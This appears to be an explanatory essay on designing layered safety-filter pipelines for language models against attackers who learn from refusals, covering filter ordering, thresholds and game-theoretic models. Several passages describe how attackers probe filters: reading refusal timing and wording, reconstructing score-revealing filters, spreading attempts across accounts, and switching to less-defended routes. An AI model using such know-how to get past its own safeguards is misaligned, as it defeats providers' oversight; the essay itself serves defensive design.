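# Designing safety filter pipelines against attackers who learn from refusals

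## Safety filters, refusals and attackers who learn

A safety filter checks a request to an AI model, the model's answer, or both, and either lets it through or stops it. Companies that offer large language models, such as Anthropic and Google, use filters because some users ask for help the company does not want to give, for instance with making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies also train the models to decline such requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) consider current training too fragile to be enough alone in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of filters at Google DeepMind. Providers therefore run several filters at once. A pipeline consists of the filters around a model, their order, and the rules that connect them.

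Every refusal gives the user some information. Someone with an honest question may rephrase it and carry on, but an attacker can do this systematically, resending altered text and keeping whichever changes seem to help. Designers have to plan for such attackers, because a pipeline that looks strong against a fixed collection of attacks can be much weaker against them.

### Where filters sit and how they err

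A safety filter can check the prompt, the model's internal activity, or the answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes production systems that combine these types of filter. An input filter reads the prompt before the model starts work, and is often a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. An output filter reads the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic built an output filter that reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless without the prompt (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

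A probe needs far less computation than a guard model because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed, while a guard model has to process the whole text afresh. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for a probe on one mid-sized open model, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Probes also add less delay. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate classifiers, 16 to 26 for probes that run on their own, and about 4 for a probe that shares the main model's computation.

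A filter can stop an honest request, which is a false refusal, or pass a harmful one, which is a miss. Most filters compute a score and stop whatever scores above a threshold, so a stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, since attacks are very rare and a filter that bothers ordinary users is hard to keep running. They gave a false alarm less than half the weight of a miss when an honest question resembled an attack, such as a request to explain a famous data breach.

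How filters are combined matters as much as the filters themselves. In an all-must-pass pipeline, a request succeeds only if every filter lets it through. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) write a simple case as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where one filter checks the prompt P, the language model answers, and another filter checks the answer. They count an attack as successful only if it passes both checks and the answer is harmful.

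In an escalating pipeline, a filter that uses little compute checks each request first and can clear it without running the filters that use more. Kramár and colleagues describe a version with two thresholds on a probe's score. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and blocks those above the upper one, and a language model decides the rest. Cunningham and colleagues ran an escalating pipeline in shadow mode on a month of production traffic, meaning that it scored the traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the pipeline as a whole would have refused 0.05% of queries. Escalation saves a lot of compute, but a harmful request that the first filter clears gets no further check.

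### Three kinds of attacker

Spam is the older and simpler case. When a mail provider's filter bounces a spammer's message, the spammer's next move depends on what kind of attacker he is.

A fixed attacker's attempts come from a distribution that does not react to the defence, so he keeps sending the same mix of messages whether or not they are blocked. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that essentially all data-mining algorithms of the time assumed data of this sort, and that spammers had already proved the assumption wrong by changing their messages to get past filters.

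A best-responding attacker knows the defence and plays the best attack against it. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer knows every parameter of the filter. He finds the change that would get his message through with the least loss to him, and makes it only if that loss is smaller than the value of a delivered message. This limits him, because an email altered too much no longer sells anything.

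A learning attacker starts without knowing the defence and uses earlier refusals to improve later attempts. Lowd and Meek (2005) introduced a formal model of this attacker in *Adversarial Learning* because they found the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker sends test messages and sees only whether the filter accepts each one. The attacker can succeed without reconstructing the filter, by finding one message that passes and is still worth sending. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, gives the practical example of a spammer who opens a dummy webmail account, sends messages to it and watches what happens to them.

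Lowd and Meek are surely right that attackers don't start with full knowledge of the defence. The best-responding attacker, who does have that knowledge, is still useful as a worst case, because he can do at least as well as someone who has the same attacks available but must discover the defence. A pipeline that withstands him will therefore withstand a learner too. But it may be impossible to build such a pipeline without unacceptable trade-offs, and then the designer has to ask how quickly a learner could become as effective as the best-responding attacker.

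The word "adaptive" is used for both kinds of attacker. In online learning, the theory of decisions made round by round, an adaptive adversary may react to the history of play, while an "oblivious" adversary's choices do not depend on the other side's actions. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) defines both terms. Security researchers often call an attack adaptive when the attacker has tuned it to a defence he already knows. A claim that a filter survived adaptive attacks can therefore refer to either the learner or the best responder.

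A filter has no single miss rate, because the rate depends on the model and, heavily, on the attacker used in the test. Xin and colleagues ran published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety training) through a range of filters, and at least one filter could detect nearly every technique. Those jailbreaks came from work aimed at the models themselves, so the result is close to what a fixed attacker would get. Alotaibi and Ahmed let automated attackers search for prompts with knowledge of the filter. One guard model cut the success rate of the first attack method from 0.74 to 0.03. A second method, with a thirtieth of the search budget, had a success rate of 0.19 against the same guard model.

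How fast a learning attacker improves depends first on the refusal signal, which is everything the attacker can observe when stopped, including the wording, the delay, the stage at which the refusal happened and any penalty. Providers choose much of this. The current version of *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's page for developers who build on its models, describes refusals that come with a category and an explanation. In an earlier version, they came with only a marker and no further message. Other parts of the signal may be accidental. If one filter takes 4 milliseconds and another takes 90, the timing of a refusal could hint at which filter produced it. A more detailed signal can help the attacker a lot. Nelson and colleagues point out that if a filter computes a weighted sum of its features and reveals that sum instead of only a yes or no, an attacker can reconstruct the whole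 filter with one more query than it has features.

The other quantity is the attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker can make before the provider cuts him off or changes the filters. Large budgets are hard to obtain, and heavy testing attracts suspicion, though Nelson and colleagues note that attackers open extra accounts to get around this. The budget therefore covers all of an attacker's accounts, and a limit on each account restricts him only if extra accounts are hard to get. For a sense of scale, red-teamers (people who attack a system at its owner's request) made about 198,000 attempts on the production version of Cunningham and colleagues' pipeline. They found one attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.

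### What the defender sets, and to what end

The defender controls six things:

- which filters to run, and at which of the three positions;
- the threshold of each filter. In one escalating pipeline, Cunningham and colleagues set the costly classifier to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and set the cheap one loosely enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal tests;
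- the order of the filters, for which Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove a simple cost-saving rule when the traffic does not change;
- what a refused user sees;
- how many refusals a user may collect before the provider slows or closes the account;
- how often the filters change.

The last three matter little in an analysis that assumes a fixed attacker, who ignores what he sees and never improves. Against an attacker who learns, they may matter more than a small improvement in any single filter.

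The objective is to limit the chance that an attacker succeeds within the attempt budget, subject to ceilings on false refusals, computing cost and delay. For a budget of *N* attempts it reads:

> minimise P(at least one success in *N* attempts)
> subject to: false-refusal rate ≤ *f*, average cost per request ≤ *c*, delay ≤ *d*.

The probability depends on both the pipeline and the attacker. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game because the defender has to commit to a design before the attacker responds to it.

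Measuring whether an attacker succeeds at least once is deliberately stricter than measuring the average miss rate. Some jailbreaks are universal, meaning that one strategy works on most of the forbidden questions in a field. An attacker who finds one can keep using it until the filters change, so the first success may be worth far more than any later one.

The ceilings reflect what providers will deploy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the report on Anthropic's earlier pipeline, states that the pipeline increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues write that figures of this size limited the system's viability, which is why its successor aimed to reduce compute and false refusals as well as improve robustness.

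A designer could instead combine everything into a single weighted sum, as Kramár and colleagues do when they set thresholds. This is convenient for tuning, but the designer must then decide how much weight to give a successful attack, and the sum counts only misses on a fixed set of test prompts. A low weighted error therefore doesn't imply a low chance that an attack succeeds within the budget. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

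### A running example

Three filters, A, B and C, illustrate the trade-offs. All the numbers are invented. A "fresh" attempt is one that uses nothing the attacker learned from earlier refusals.

| Filter | Cost per request | Honest requests refused | Chance that a fresh attack attempt passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 unit | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| B | 4 units | 1% | 0.1 |
| C | 20 units | 1% | 0.05 |
| A, B and C, all-must-pass | up to 25 units | about 2.48% | 0.001 |

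Most traffic is honest, and filters A, B and C err independently. An honest request passes all three with probability 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9752, so about 2.48% of honest requests are refused. A fresh attack attempt passes with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001. The order of the filters affects neither probability, only the cost of running them, at least until attackers start to learn from refusals.

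A false-refusal rate of 2.48% is about fifty times what Cunningham and colleagues report, and no large provider would be happy with it, but it makes the effect on honest users easy to see. If 100 of every million requests are attacks, the pipeline refuses about 24,800 honest requests and nearly all of the 100 attacks, so more than 99% of refusals go to honest users. Anything the defender does to refused users to frustrate attackers will therefore mostly affect honest people.

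The figure of 0.001 applies differently to each attacker. A fixed attacker with 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, and with 1,000 attempts the probability is about 63%. The figure is irrelevant for a best-responding attacker, because if any text passes A, B and C and still draws out a harmful answer, he sends it first. A learning attacker has the same 0.001 chance on his first attempt, because he has not yet seen a refusal. From the second attempt on, his chances depend on what the first refusal revealed and how well he uses it, so they can't be read from the table.

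Assuming independence is also optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the performance of seven safeguards used together with an estimate based on measuring each one separately. The estimated false refusal rate on benign test prompts was 0.60, but the measured rate was 0.83. The estimate was also too optimistic about attacks in every comparison precise enough to tell. This is partly because some safeguards alter the prompt, so the next one receives different text than it did when tested alone. The products in the table are therefore a starting point for A, B and C, and a real pipeline with the same individual error rates could do noticeably worse.

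## Ordering filters when the attacks do not change

In an all-must-pass pipeline, each filter runs only on the requests that the earlier filters let through, so the order of the filters changes how much computing the pipeline needs. Finding the order that needs the least computing for a fixed mix of honest requests and attacks is an old problem with a short solution. Designers can still use that solution, but it only minimizes computing, and in a safety pipeline the reduction is small.

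### The rule and its proof

Suppose filter i costs cᵢ units per request and passes a request with probability pᵢ, regardless of what the other filters decide. Every request reaches the first filter, a fraction p₁ reaches the second, and a fraction p₁p₂ reaches the third. The expected cost per request of running n filters in the order 1, 2, …, n is therefore:

> c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + … + p₁p₂⋯pₙ₋₁cₙ

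Running the filters in increasing order of c/(1 − p) uses the least computing. Since 1 − p is the share of requests that a filter stops, the ratio is the computing used per request stopped. A filter that never stops anything has an infinite ratio and goes last.

The proof compares two orders that differ only in the positions of two neighbours, i and j. Let P be the probability that a request gets as far as this pair. With i in front, the pair adds P(cᵢ + pᵢcⱼ) to the expected cost, and with j in front it adds P(cⱼ + pⱼcᵢ). The swap changes nothing else, because the filters before the pair run on the same requests as before, and a request gets past the pair with probability pᵢpⱼ either way. So putting i in front is at least as cheap exactly when

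> cᵢ + pᵢcⱼ ≤ cⱼ + pⱼcᵢ,
> which rearranges to cᵢ(1 − pⱼ) ≤ cⱼ(1 − pᵢ),
> and then to cᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) ≤ cⱼ/(1 − pⱼ).

Any unsorted order has at least two adjacent filters out of order. Swapping them never raises the cost, and repeating such swaps sorts the whole list, so no order has a lower cost than the sorted one.

Putting the filter that uses the least compute first can be a mistake. Suppose a keyword list uses 1 unit of compute per request and stops 1% of requests, while a classifier uses 4 units and stops 50%. Their ratios of compute to fraction stopped are 1/0.01 = 100 and 4/0.5 = 8, so the classifier should go first because its ratio is lower. That order uses an average of 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units per request. Putting the keyword list first uses 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96, because the classifier still has to run on 99% of requests.

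Putting the filter that stops the most first can be a much worse mistake. If one filter costs 100 units and stops 60%, and another costs 1 unit and stops 50%, the average total cost is 100.4 units with the stricter filter first and 51 units with the cheaper filter first.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule is much older than language models. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, a review of research on testing a system one part at a time, credits it to a 1972 paper by Butterworth on fault testing. Database researchers needed it because the records a query returns must often satisfy several conditions, some of which take far longer to check than others. Hellerstein and Stonebraker (1993), in *Predicate Migration*, trace the rule to W. E. Smith's 1956 work on job scheduling. They also cite earlier database papers for it, including Hanani (1977), *An Optimal Evaluation of Boolean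 Expressions in an Online Query System*.

Hellerstein and Stonebraker sort by (p − 1)/c, lowest first, which gives the same order as c/(1 − p). One of their test queries retrieves satellite maps from a particular week and frequency channel with more than 1% snow cover. Checking the week and channel is quick, but checking the snow cover means analysing an image. Sorting cut the query's running time from about 20 minutes and 38 seconds to 3.3 seconds.

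The rule was well established by 2009, when *Algorithms for Distributional and Adversarial Pipelined Filter Ordering Problems* (Condon, Deshpande and colleagues) called this the classical version of the problem and credited its solution to several earlier papers.

Paranjape and colleagues restated the rule in 2026 for the staged filtering that large internet services use in ranking, spam detection and fraud detection. They cite Smith but none of the database papers, though their theorem and its swapping proof are the same. They also ran 500 simulations, each sending a million items through 50 filters with random costs between 1 and 100 and random pass probabilities between 0.4 and 1. The rule's order had the lowest total cost in every run. Sorting by cost alone was always worse, but its results were fairly stable. Sorting by pass probability alone gave erratic results, and the total cost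 was sometimes extremely high.

The simulated filters were independent, as the theorem requires, so the sorted order was almost certain to do at least as well as the others. The simulation adds a comparison of the two shortcuts. A designer who knows only one of the two numbers for each filter is better off knowing the cost, at least when costs vary as widely as they did here.

### How much the order saves in a safety pipeline

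The filters in that simulation stopped 30% of the items that reached them on average. Safety filters stop far less, because nearly all of their traffic is honest. On honest requests, filter A in the running example has a ratio of 1/0.005 = 200, B has 4/0.01 = 400 and C has 20/0.01 = 2,000, so the cheapest order is A, B, C. Compare it with the reverse:

> A, B, C: 1 + 0.995 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.99 × 20 ≈ 24.68 units
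> C, B, A: 20 + 0.99 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 ≈ 24.94 units

A completely wrong order raises the cost by about 1%. Small errors in the estimates matter even less. If a designer mismeasured A's refusal rate and put B before A, the cost would rise from 24.68 to 24.69.

The difference is small because a request that passes every filter uses the full 25 units in any order. Such requests make up 97.52% of honest traffic, so no order can bring the average below 0.9752 × 25 = 24.38 units. If any pipeline that requires requests to pass every filter refuses a fraction *f* of them, stopping early can save at most a fraction *f* of the total used by running every filter on every request. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, and at that rate stopping early can save at most one part in 2,000. Their pipeline saved far more by letting a probe clear most requests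 early, which the c/(1 − p) rule doesn't cover.

Order makes a bigger difference when handling attacks. A fresh attack attempt takes 2.2 units on average in the order A, B, C, because A stops four out of five attempts and uses only 1 unit on each. In the order C, B, A, it takes 20.2 units. But with 100 attacks per million requests, the difference averages only about 0.002 units per request. It would be substantial only if attacks made up a large share of traffic. If half of all requests were attacks, the average would be about 13.4 units per request with A first and 22.6 with C first.

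A designer who cares about delay might run filters A, B and C at the same time instead of ordering them. This uses 25 units for every request, about 1.3% more than the most efficient order, but the user waits only for the slowest filter instead of for all three in turn. A provider may well be happy to give up the small saving that the ordering rule achieves.

Some orders are also impossible, since an output filter cannot run before the model has produced an answer. Hellerstein and Stonebraker face the same problem with database conditions that only make sense after an earlier step. They use a result by Monma and Sidney, which shows that if one step has to come before another but has the worse ratio, the most efficient order puts no freely movable step between them, so the pair can be treated as a single filter. Suppose the model uses 1,000 units of compute and stops nothing, and an output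 filter uses 20 units and stops 1% of answers. Together they use 1,020 units and stop 1%, a ratio of 102,000, so input filters with ratios in the hundreds belong in front of the model. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order becomes hard when the constraints can take any form, but those in a safety pipeline are usually this simple.

### Filters that stop the same requests

The rule assumes that the filters are independent, but real filters often aren't. Two guard models with similar training data tend to stop the same requests, so the second stops few that the first lets through.

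Babu, Motwani and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters*, give an extreme example. Numbers from 1 to 100 arrive equally often, and each filter takes the same time to run. All the filters but one are identical and pass only the numbers up to 49, while the unique filter passes only the numbers from 50 up. Measured separately, each identical filter stops 51% of the numbers and the unique one stops 49%, so the c/(1 − p) rule puts the unique filter last. But once one identical filter has run, the others stop nothing more, and the unique filter would stop everything that remains. With ten filters, the rule leads to an average of 5.41 checks per number, while running the unique filter second needs only 1.49. The gap grows with each identical filter added.

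The mix of attacks and honest requests can also make the filters' decisions correlated, even if A and B err independently on each type of request. In the flood, where half of all requests are attacks, filter B stops 45.5% of all traffic but only about 16% of what A lets through, because A has already removed most of the attacks. With 100 attacks per million requests, the effect is negligible.

Finding the order of correlated filters that uses the least computation is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast on every large case. Ünlüyurt credits this result to Kaplan, Kushilevitz and Mansour, who also found a method that produces an order using at most four times the minimum computation.

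Babu and colleagues prove the same factor of four for a greedy method, which starts with the filter that stops the most requests per unit of cost. It then measures the remaining filters again on only the requests that the chosen filters passed, picks the one that stops the most per unit of cost, and repeats until no filters are left. If the filters are independent, measuring again changes nothing and the method gives the c/(1 − p) order.

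Their full algorithm, A-Greedy, updates the filter order as the traffic changes. A stopped item normally goes no further, so there is no record of what the later filters would have done with it. A-Greedy therefore runs a random sample of stopped items through the remaining filters and keeps the results for a recent window, such as the last 10,000 sampled items. When these results show that a later filter would do better in an earlier position, the algorithm moves it there. The designer can require a minimum margin, so that two nearly equal filters don't keep swapping places.

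Once the traffic and the filters have settled down, A-Greedy is guaranteed to choose an order that needs at most four times the minimum processing. The bound is tighter for small collections of filters (2.35 times for 20 filters), and in the experiments A-Greedy usually found the order that needed the least processing. Sampling adds processing of its own, and the variants that Babu and colleagues propose to reduce it either react more slowly to changes or can settle on a poor order.

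I doubt many safety pipelines need any of these methods to save money. Three filters have 6 possible orders and seven have 5,040, so a provider can run every filter on a sample of traffic and calculate what each order would have cost. Sampling is still a good idea because it shows which filters stop requests that all the others would miss.

### Why reordering alone does not stop attacks

Suppose filters A, B and C all read the same text and keep no memory of earlier requests, and the pipeline accepts a text exactly when all three filters accept it. The order of the filters then doesn't change which texts the pipeline accepts. A best-responding attacker who has a text that gets past the filters in the order A, B, C can also use it against the order C, B, A.

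Database researchers define filters so that their order does not affect the result. Babu and colleagues work with "commutative" filters, where a record appears in the result if and only if every filter passes it, so they can choose an order solely to reduce processing. The order or structure of a safety pipeline can still matter to an attacker in four ways.

One is early clearance, where a filter can accept a record without running the later stages, as in an escalating pipeline. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a method for filtering records in stages, gives an example with three stages and invented costs of 1, 3 and 20 units. A record scores 0.85 at the first stage and 0.90 at the second. If the first stage accepts scores above 0.80, it accepts the record at a cost of 1 unit. If the first threshold is 0.90 instead, the record moves on to the second stage, which accepts it at a total cost of 4 units.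 If the second threshold also rises, from 0.85 to 0.95, the record reaches the last stage and the total is 24 units. In the running example, if the first filter cleared everything it didn't stop, a fresh attack would succeed with probability 0.2 if A came first and 0.05 if C came first.

Refusals can also reveal the order. If the pipeline stops at the first refusal and the attacker can tell which filter refused him, a refusal from B shows that his text got past A. If C came first, it might refuse the same text, and he would learn nothing about A or B. The same texts pass in either order, but the attacker learns different things about which ones pass.

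The text may also change between stages, as it did with some of the safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. For instance, a stage that translates prompts into English can help only the filters that come after it.

Finally, filters may keep records of past refusals. Suppose C counts suspicious requests from each account and the provider suspends accounts with high counts. With C at the end, only 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of fresh attack attempts reach it, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts adds about two to his count. With C in front, all 100 reach it, and it stops and counts about 95. A shared counter that includes the refusals of all three filters would remove most of this difference.

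These considerations should usually decide the order. In the running example, reversing the lowest-cost order adds about 1% to the cost, so a designer with a security reason to put C first can do so. The c/(1 − p) rule is useful for choosing between orders that are equally secure.

### Which assumptions a learning attacker breaks

Babu and colleagues consider the traffic and filters settled when the mix of incoming items, the mix of items that pass any given group of filters, and each filter's average running time all stay constant. A learning attacker changes the mix of incoming items because his next attempt depends on his last refusal. He also changes the mix of items that pass, since he revises his attempts to get past particular filters. He may even change the average running times, if his attempts get longer and the filters take more time to read them.

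An attacker who learns from refusals also makes attempts that are not independent, because each one builds on those before it. The calculation in the previous section, which gave a fixed attacker a 9.5% chance of success in 100 attempts, treated each attempt as a new draw with the same odds.

Some research on ordering uses weaker assumptions, but none of it describes an attacker who learns from refusals. Ünlüyurt reviews work on tests that sometimes give the wrong answer, where the designer limits the probability of a wrong final verdict. The error rates are still fixed, whereas a learning attacker becomes more likely to get through as he keeps trying. Ünlüyurt also suggests future research on orders that still work well when the estimated costs and probabilities are wrong. Paranjape and colleagues likewise leave correlated and adaptive filters to future work.

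Condon and colleagues study an adversary who tries to waste the system's computing, and they counter him by choosing the filter order at random. They concede that assuming such a powerful adversary is hard to justify in practice, because real data tends not to be as bad as possible. That seems right for databases. Safety filters do face a real adversary, but he wants an answer from the model and has no particular interest in how much computing the filters use.

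All of this has little effect on cost. Suppose the attackers behind the 100 attacks per million requests all learned to get past A, B and C. Each attack would then cost 25 units instead of 2.2, raising the average cost per request by about 0.002 units. Refusals would fall from about 24,900 per million requests to about 24,800. A provider who watched only average costs and refusal rates, the kind of statistics A-Greedy uses, could easily miss that the pipeline no longer stopped any attacks.

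## Stating the design problem as a game

The c/(1 − p) rule takes the mix of attacks as given. To plan for attackers who react, a designer also has to model what they want, what they see and how they choose their next attempt. Researchers have used game theory to do this for spam filters, airport patrols and, more recently, language models, though none of their games covers the whole problem of designing a filter pipeline.

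### The rules and the payoffs

The players are a defender and an attacker. Honest users are not players, because they send what they would have sent anyway. The game runs as follows:

1. The defender commits to a design by setting the six things listed in the first section.
2. The attacker sends an attempt.
3. The pipeline passes or stops it, and an attacker who is stopped sees the refusal signal.
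4. The attacker revises his beliefs about the defence and tries again, until he succeeds or has used up his budget of *N* attempts.

Only a learning attacker revises anything in step 4. The payoffs are:

> attacker: V × P(success within *N* attempts) − k × (expected refusals)
> defender: −H × P(success within *N* attempts) − F × (honest requests refused) − (computing cost)

Here V is the value of a success to the attacker, H is the harm that success does, k is the attacker's loss from a refusal, such as a lost account, and F is the loss from refusing one honest request. The first section set limits on false refusals and cost instead of penalties, but lowering a limit acts like raising a penalty.

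### Why the game is not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Filter design is not zero-sum, because the defender also loses by refusing legitimate requests. If it were, the best pipeline would refuse every request, since the attacker would then get nothing.

The running example shows how much the design depends on the harm assigned to successful attacks and false refusals. Adding C to filters A and B reduces the share of fresh attack attempts that pass from 2% to 0.1%. With 100 attacks per million requests, C stops about 1.9 more attacks but refuses about 9,850 more honest requests. Ignoring the cost of computing, C is worth adding against these attacks only if one success does more harm than about 5,200 false refusals. The decision is easy if a successful attacker gets help with a biological weapon, and much harder if the attacker gets an insulting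 poem.

Games that aren't zero-sum are usually harder to solve, but false refusals turn out to be a mild complication. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a defender who faces an attacker with probability p and an honest user otherwise. The payoffs from an attack v are:

> attacker: R(v), minus c_d if the classifier flags v
> defender: minus the attacker's payoff, minus ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (share of honest users flagged)

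R(v) is the reward from the attack, c_d the penalty for getting caught and c_fa the penalty for a false alarm. The false-alarm term depends only on the classifier, so giving the attacker that amount as a bonus would not change how he ranks his attacks, but it would make the two payoffs sum to zero. The original game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, which a computer can solve quickly. The defender's equilibrium strategy also has the best worst-case payoff.

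Dritsoula and colleagues assume the attacker keeps his reward even when he is caught. This fits a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it. They say it doesn't fit spam, because a blocked email earns nothing. A blocked request to a language model is like a blocked email, so their formulas for the equilibrium don't carry over to safety filters. The argument about the bonus still applies, because it requires only that honest traffic be independent of the attacker's choices.

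The argument fails if the attacker's gains aren't proportional to the harm. Someone who wants to boast about a jailbreak may value all forbidden answers equally, while the provider cares far more about some answers than others. The game is then not equivalent to a zero-sum game, so the defender has to estimate what attackers want.

### Committing first

The order of moves comes from strategic classification, the study of people who alter their features to pass a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his features at a cost before Jury classifies him. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes a change that gets him accepted if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

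Their example is a school that has noticed that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on this basis, parents will buy books. Suppose it wants families with at least 100 books, and families are willing to buy up to 50 more. If the school requires 100, every family with 50 or more gets in. If it requires 150, only families that started with at least 100 do. The stricter rule admits the right families, but a family with 120 books has to buy 30 more to get a place it already deserved.

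A safety filter can use the same kind of margin as long as disguising a request leaves the attacker worse off, for example with a less useful answer. If he can reword the request without losing anything, no margin is large enough. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal classifier when the cost function has a simple form, as it does with the books. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard for general cost functions.

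Contestant knows the classifier, so he is a best responder. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy an unreliable defence because outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies what happens when Jury doesn't publish the classifier and Contestant has to estimate it from examples, which makes him more like a learning attacker. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) repeats the game with a new classifier in each round. In that version the designer learns, while each new person already knows the current classifier.

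Committing first might seem like a handicap, but it can help. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give this example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays a, which gives the leader 1 more than b whatever the follower does. The follower then plays c, and the leader gets 1. Suppose instead that the leader commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b. The follower now gets 0.5 on average from either reply, and if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing d, the leader gets 2.5 on average. Weighting the coin slightly towards b removes the tie and makes d the follower's better reply. If ties go the leader's way, a leader who can commit to random choices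 never does worse than in a simultaneous game. In a zero-sum game, the leader does equally well either way.

A defender may not know whether attackers have studied the defence. Korzhyk and colleagues show that in many security games this doesn't matter, because the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. Their proof requires that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them. The result can fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once, as someone with many accounts can. The defender moves first only while attackers react faster than the filters change.

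### Two routes and three attackers

Suppose attackers can reach the same target by two routes, X and Y, such as a chat app and a coding tool. Strong filters on both would refuse too many honest users, so the defender can protect only one. A protected route lets through 10% of attack attempts, and an unprotected one lets through 60%. In the past, 90% of attacks came through X.

Against a fixed attacker who keeps to this pattern, defending X is clearly best:

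> defend X: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 15% of attempts pass
> defend Y: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 55% of attempts pass

A best-responding attacker knows that X has the strong filters, so he uses Y every time and gets 60% of his attempts through. Moving the strong filters to Y permanently would only make him switch to X.

The defender can do better by choosing at random which route gets the strong filters. If they are on X with probability q, an attempt by X passes with probability 0.6 − 0.5q and an attempt by Y with probability 0.1 + 0.5q. The attacker takes the route with the higher probability, so the defender's best choice is q = 0.5, which makes both probabilities 35%. The defender has to draw again for every attempt and keep the result hidden, because an attacker who could see where the strong filters were would pick the route without them and pass 60% of the time.

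A learning attacker falls between these cases. Suppose he knows the percentages but not which route has the strong filters, and thinks X and Y are equally likely to be the defended one. He starts with X, which is in fact defended. The chance of a refusal there is 90% if X is defended and 40% if it isn't, so after one refusal he puts the probability that X is defended at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. He now gives an attempt through Y a 45% chance of passing, against 25% for X, so he switches. If he is refused at Y too, the two refusals cancel out and he again thinks the routes are equally likely to be defended.

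The table gives the chance of at least one success, assuming that attempts pass or fail independently:

| Defence and attacker | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend X, fixed attacker | 15% | 28% | 39% |
| Always defend X, learning attacker | 10% | 64% | 77% |
| Always defend X, best-responding attacker | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| New random choice each time, any attacker | 35% | 58% | 73% |

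The best defence against this learner depends on how many attempts he has. If he has one, always defending X limits his chance of success to 10%. If he has two, choosing at random before each attempt is better. Choosing at random once and then leaving the filters in place is no better than always defending X, because he can still learn from the first refusal, and his chance over two attempts is again 64%.

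Random choice makes the attacker's knowledge useless, but it doesn't make the filters stronger. All three attackers still have a 73% chance of succeeding within three attempts. Against the fixed attacker, random choice is much worse than defending X.

### What a learner adds to a best responder

A best responder fails only through bad luck, while a learner also fails because he doesn't know the defence. With X always defended, the best responder is refused about 0.7 times on average before his first success, the learner about 1.8 times, and the fixed attacker about 5.7 times. A rule that closes accounts after a few refusals therefore hinders the learner more than the best responder, and the learner's extra refusals give the provider more chances to notice him.

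A defender might also shape what the learner learns. The relevant theory concerns "no-regret" learners, who do nearly as well over many rounds as the best single action would have done in hindsight. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that under mild conditions the opponent of such a learner can get at least (W − ε)T − o(T) over T rounds. Here W is the leader's payoff in the one-shot Stackelberg game, ε can be as small as the opponent likes, and o(T) becomes negligible compared with T. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, point out that the opponent can achieve this by playing the one-shot Stackelberg strategy in every round. So a defender who prepares for a best responder does about as well, on average, against a no-regret learner.

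In some games the defender can do better still. Many common learning methods favour the action with the best average record so far. Deng and colleagues show that an opponent can exploit this by changing strategy over time, for example by building up a good record for one action and then making that action a bad choice. But *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites their result that an opponent can get at most W, up to a negligible term, against learners with a stronger property called no swap regret. Such a learner couldn't have done much better by replacing one action with another every time it used the first.

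The trick also fails in any game that becomes zero-sum once the attacker receives the bonus described above. The bonus doesn't affect the learner's regret, and in a zero-sum game a no-regret learner already holds the opponent to W. A defender can therefore gain by steering only if something besides false refusals keeps the game from being zero-sum, for instance effort that the attacker would like to avoid.

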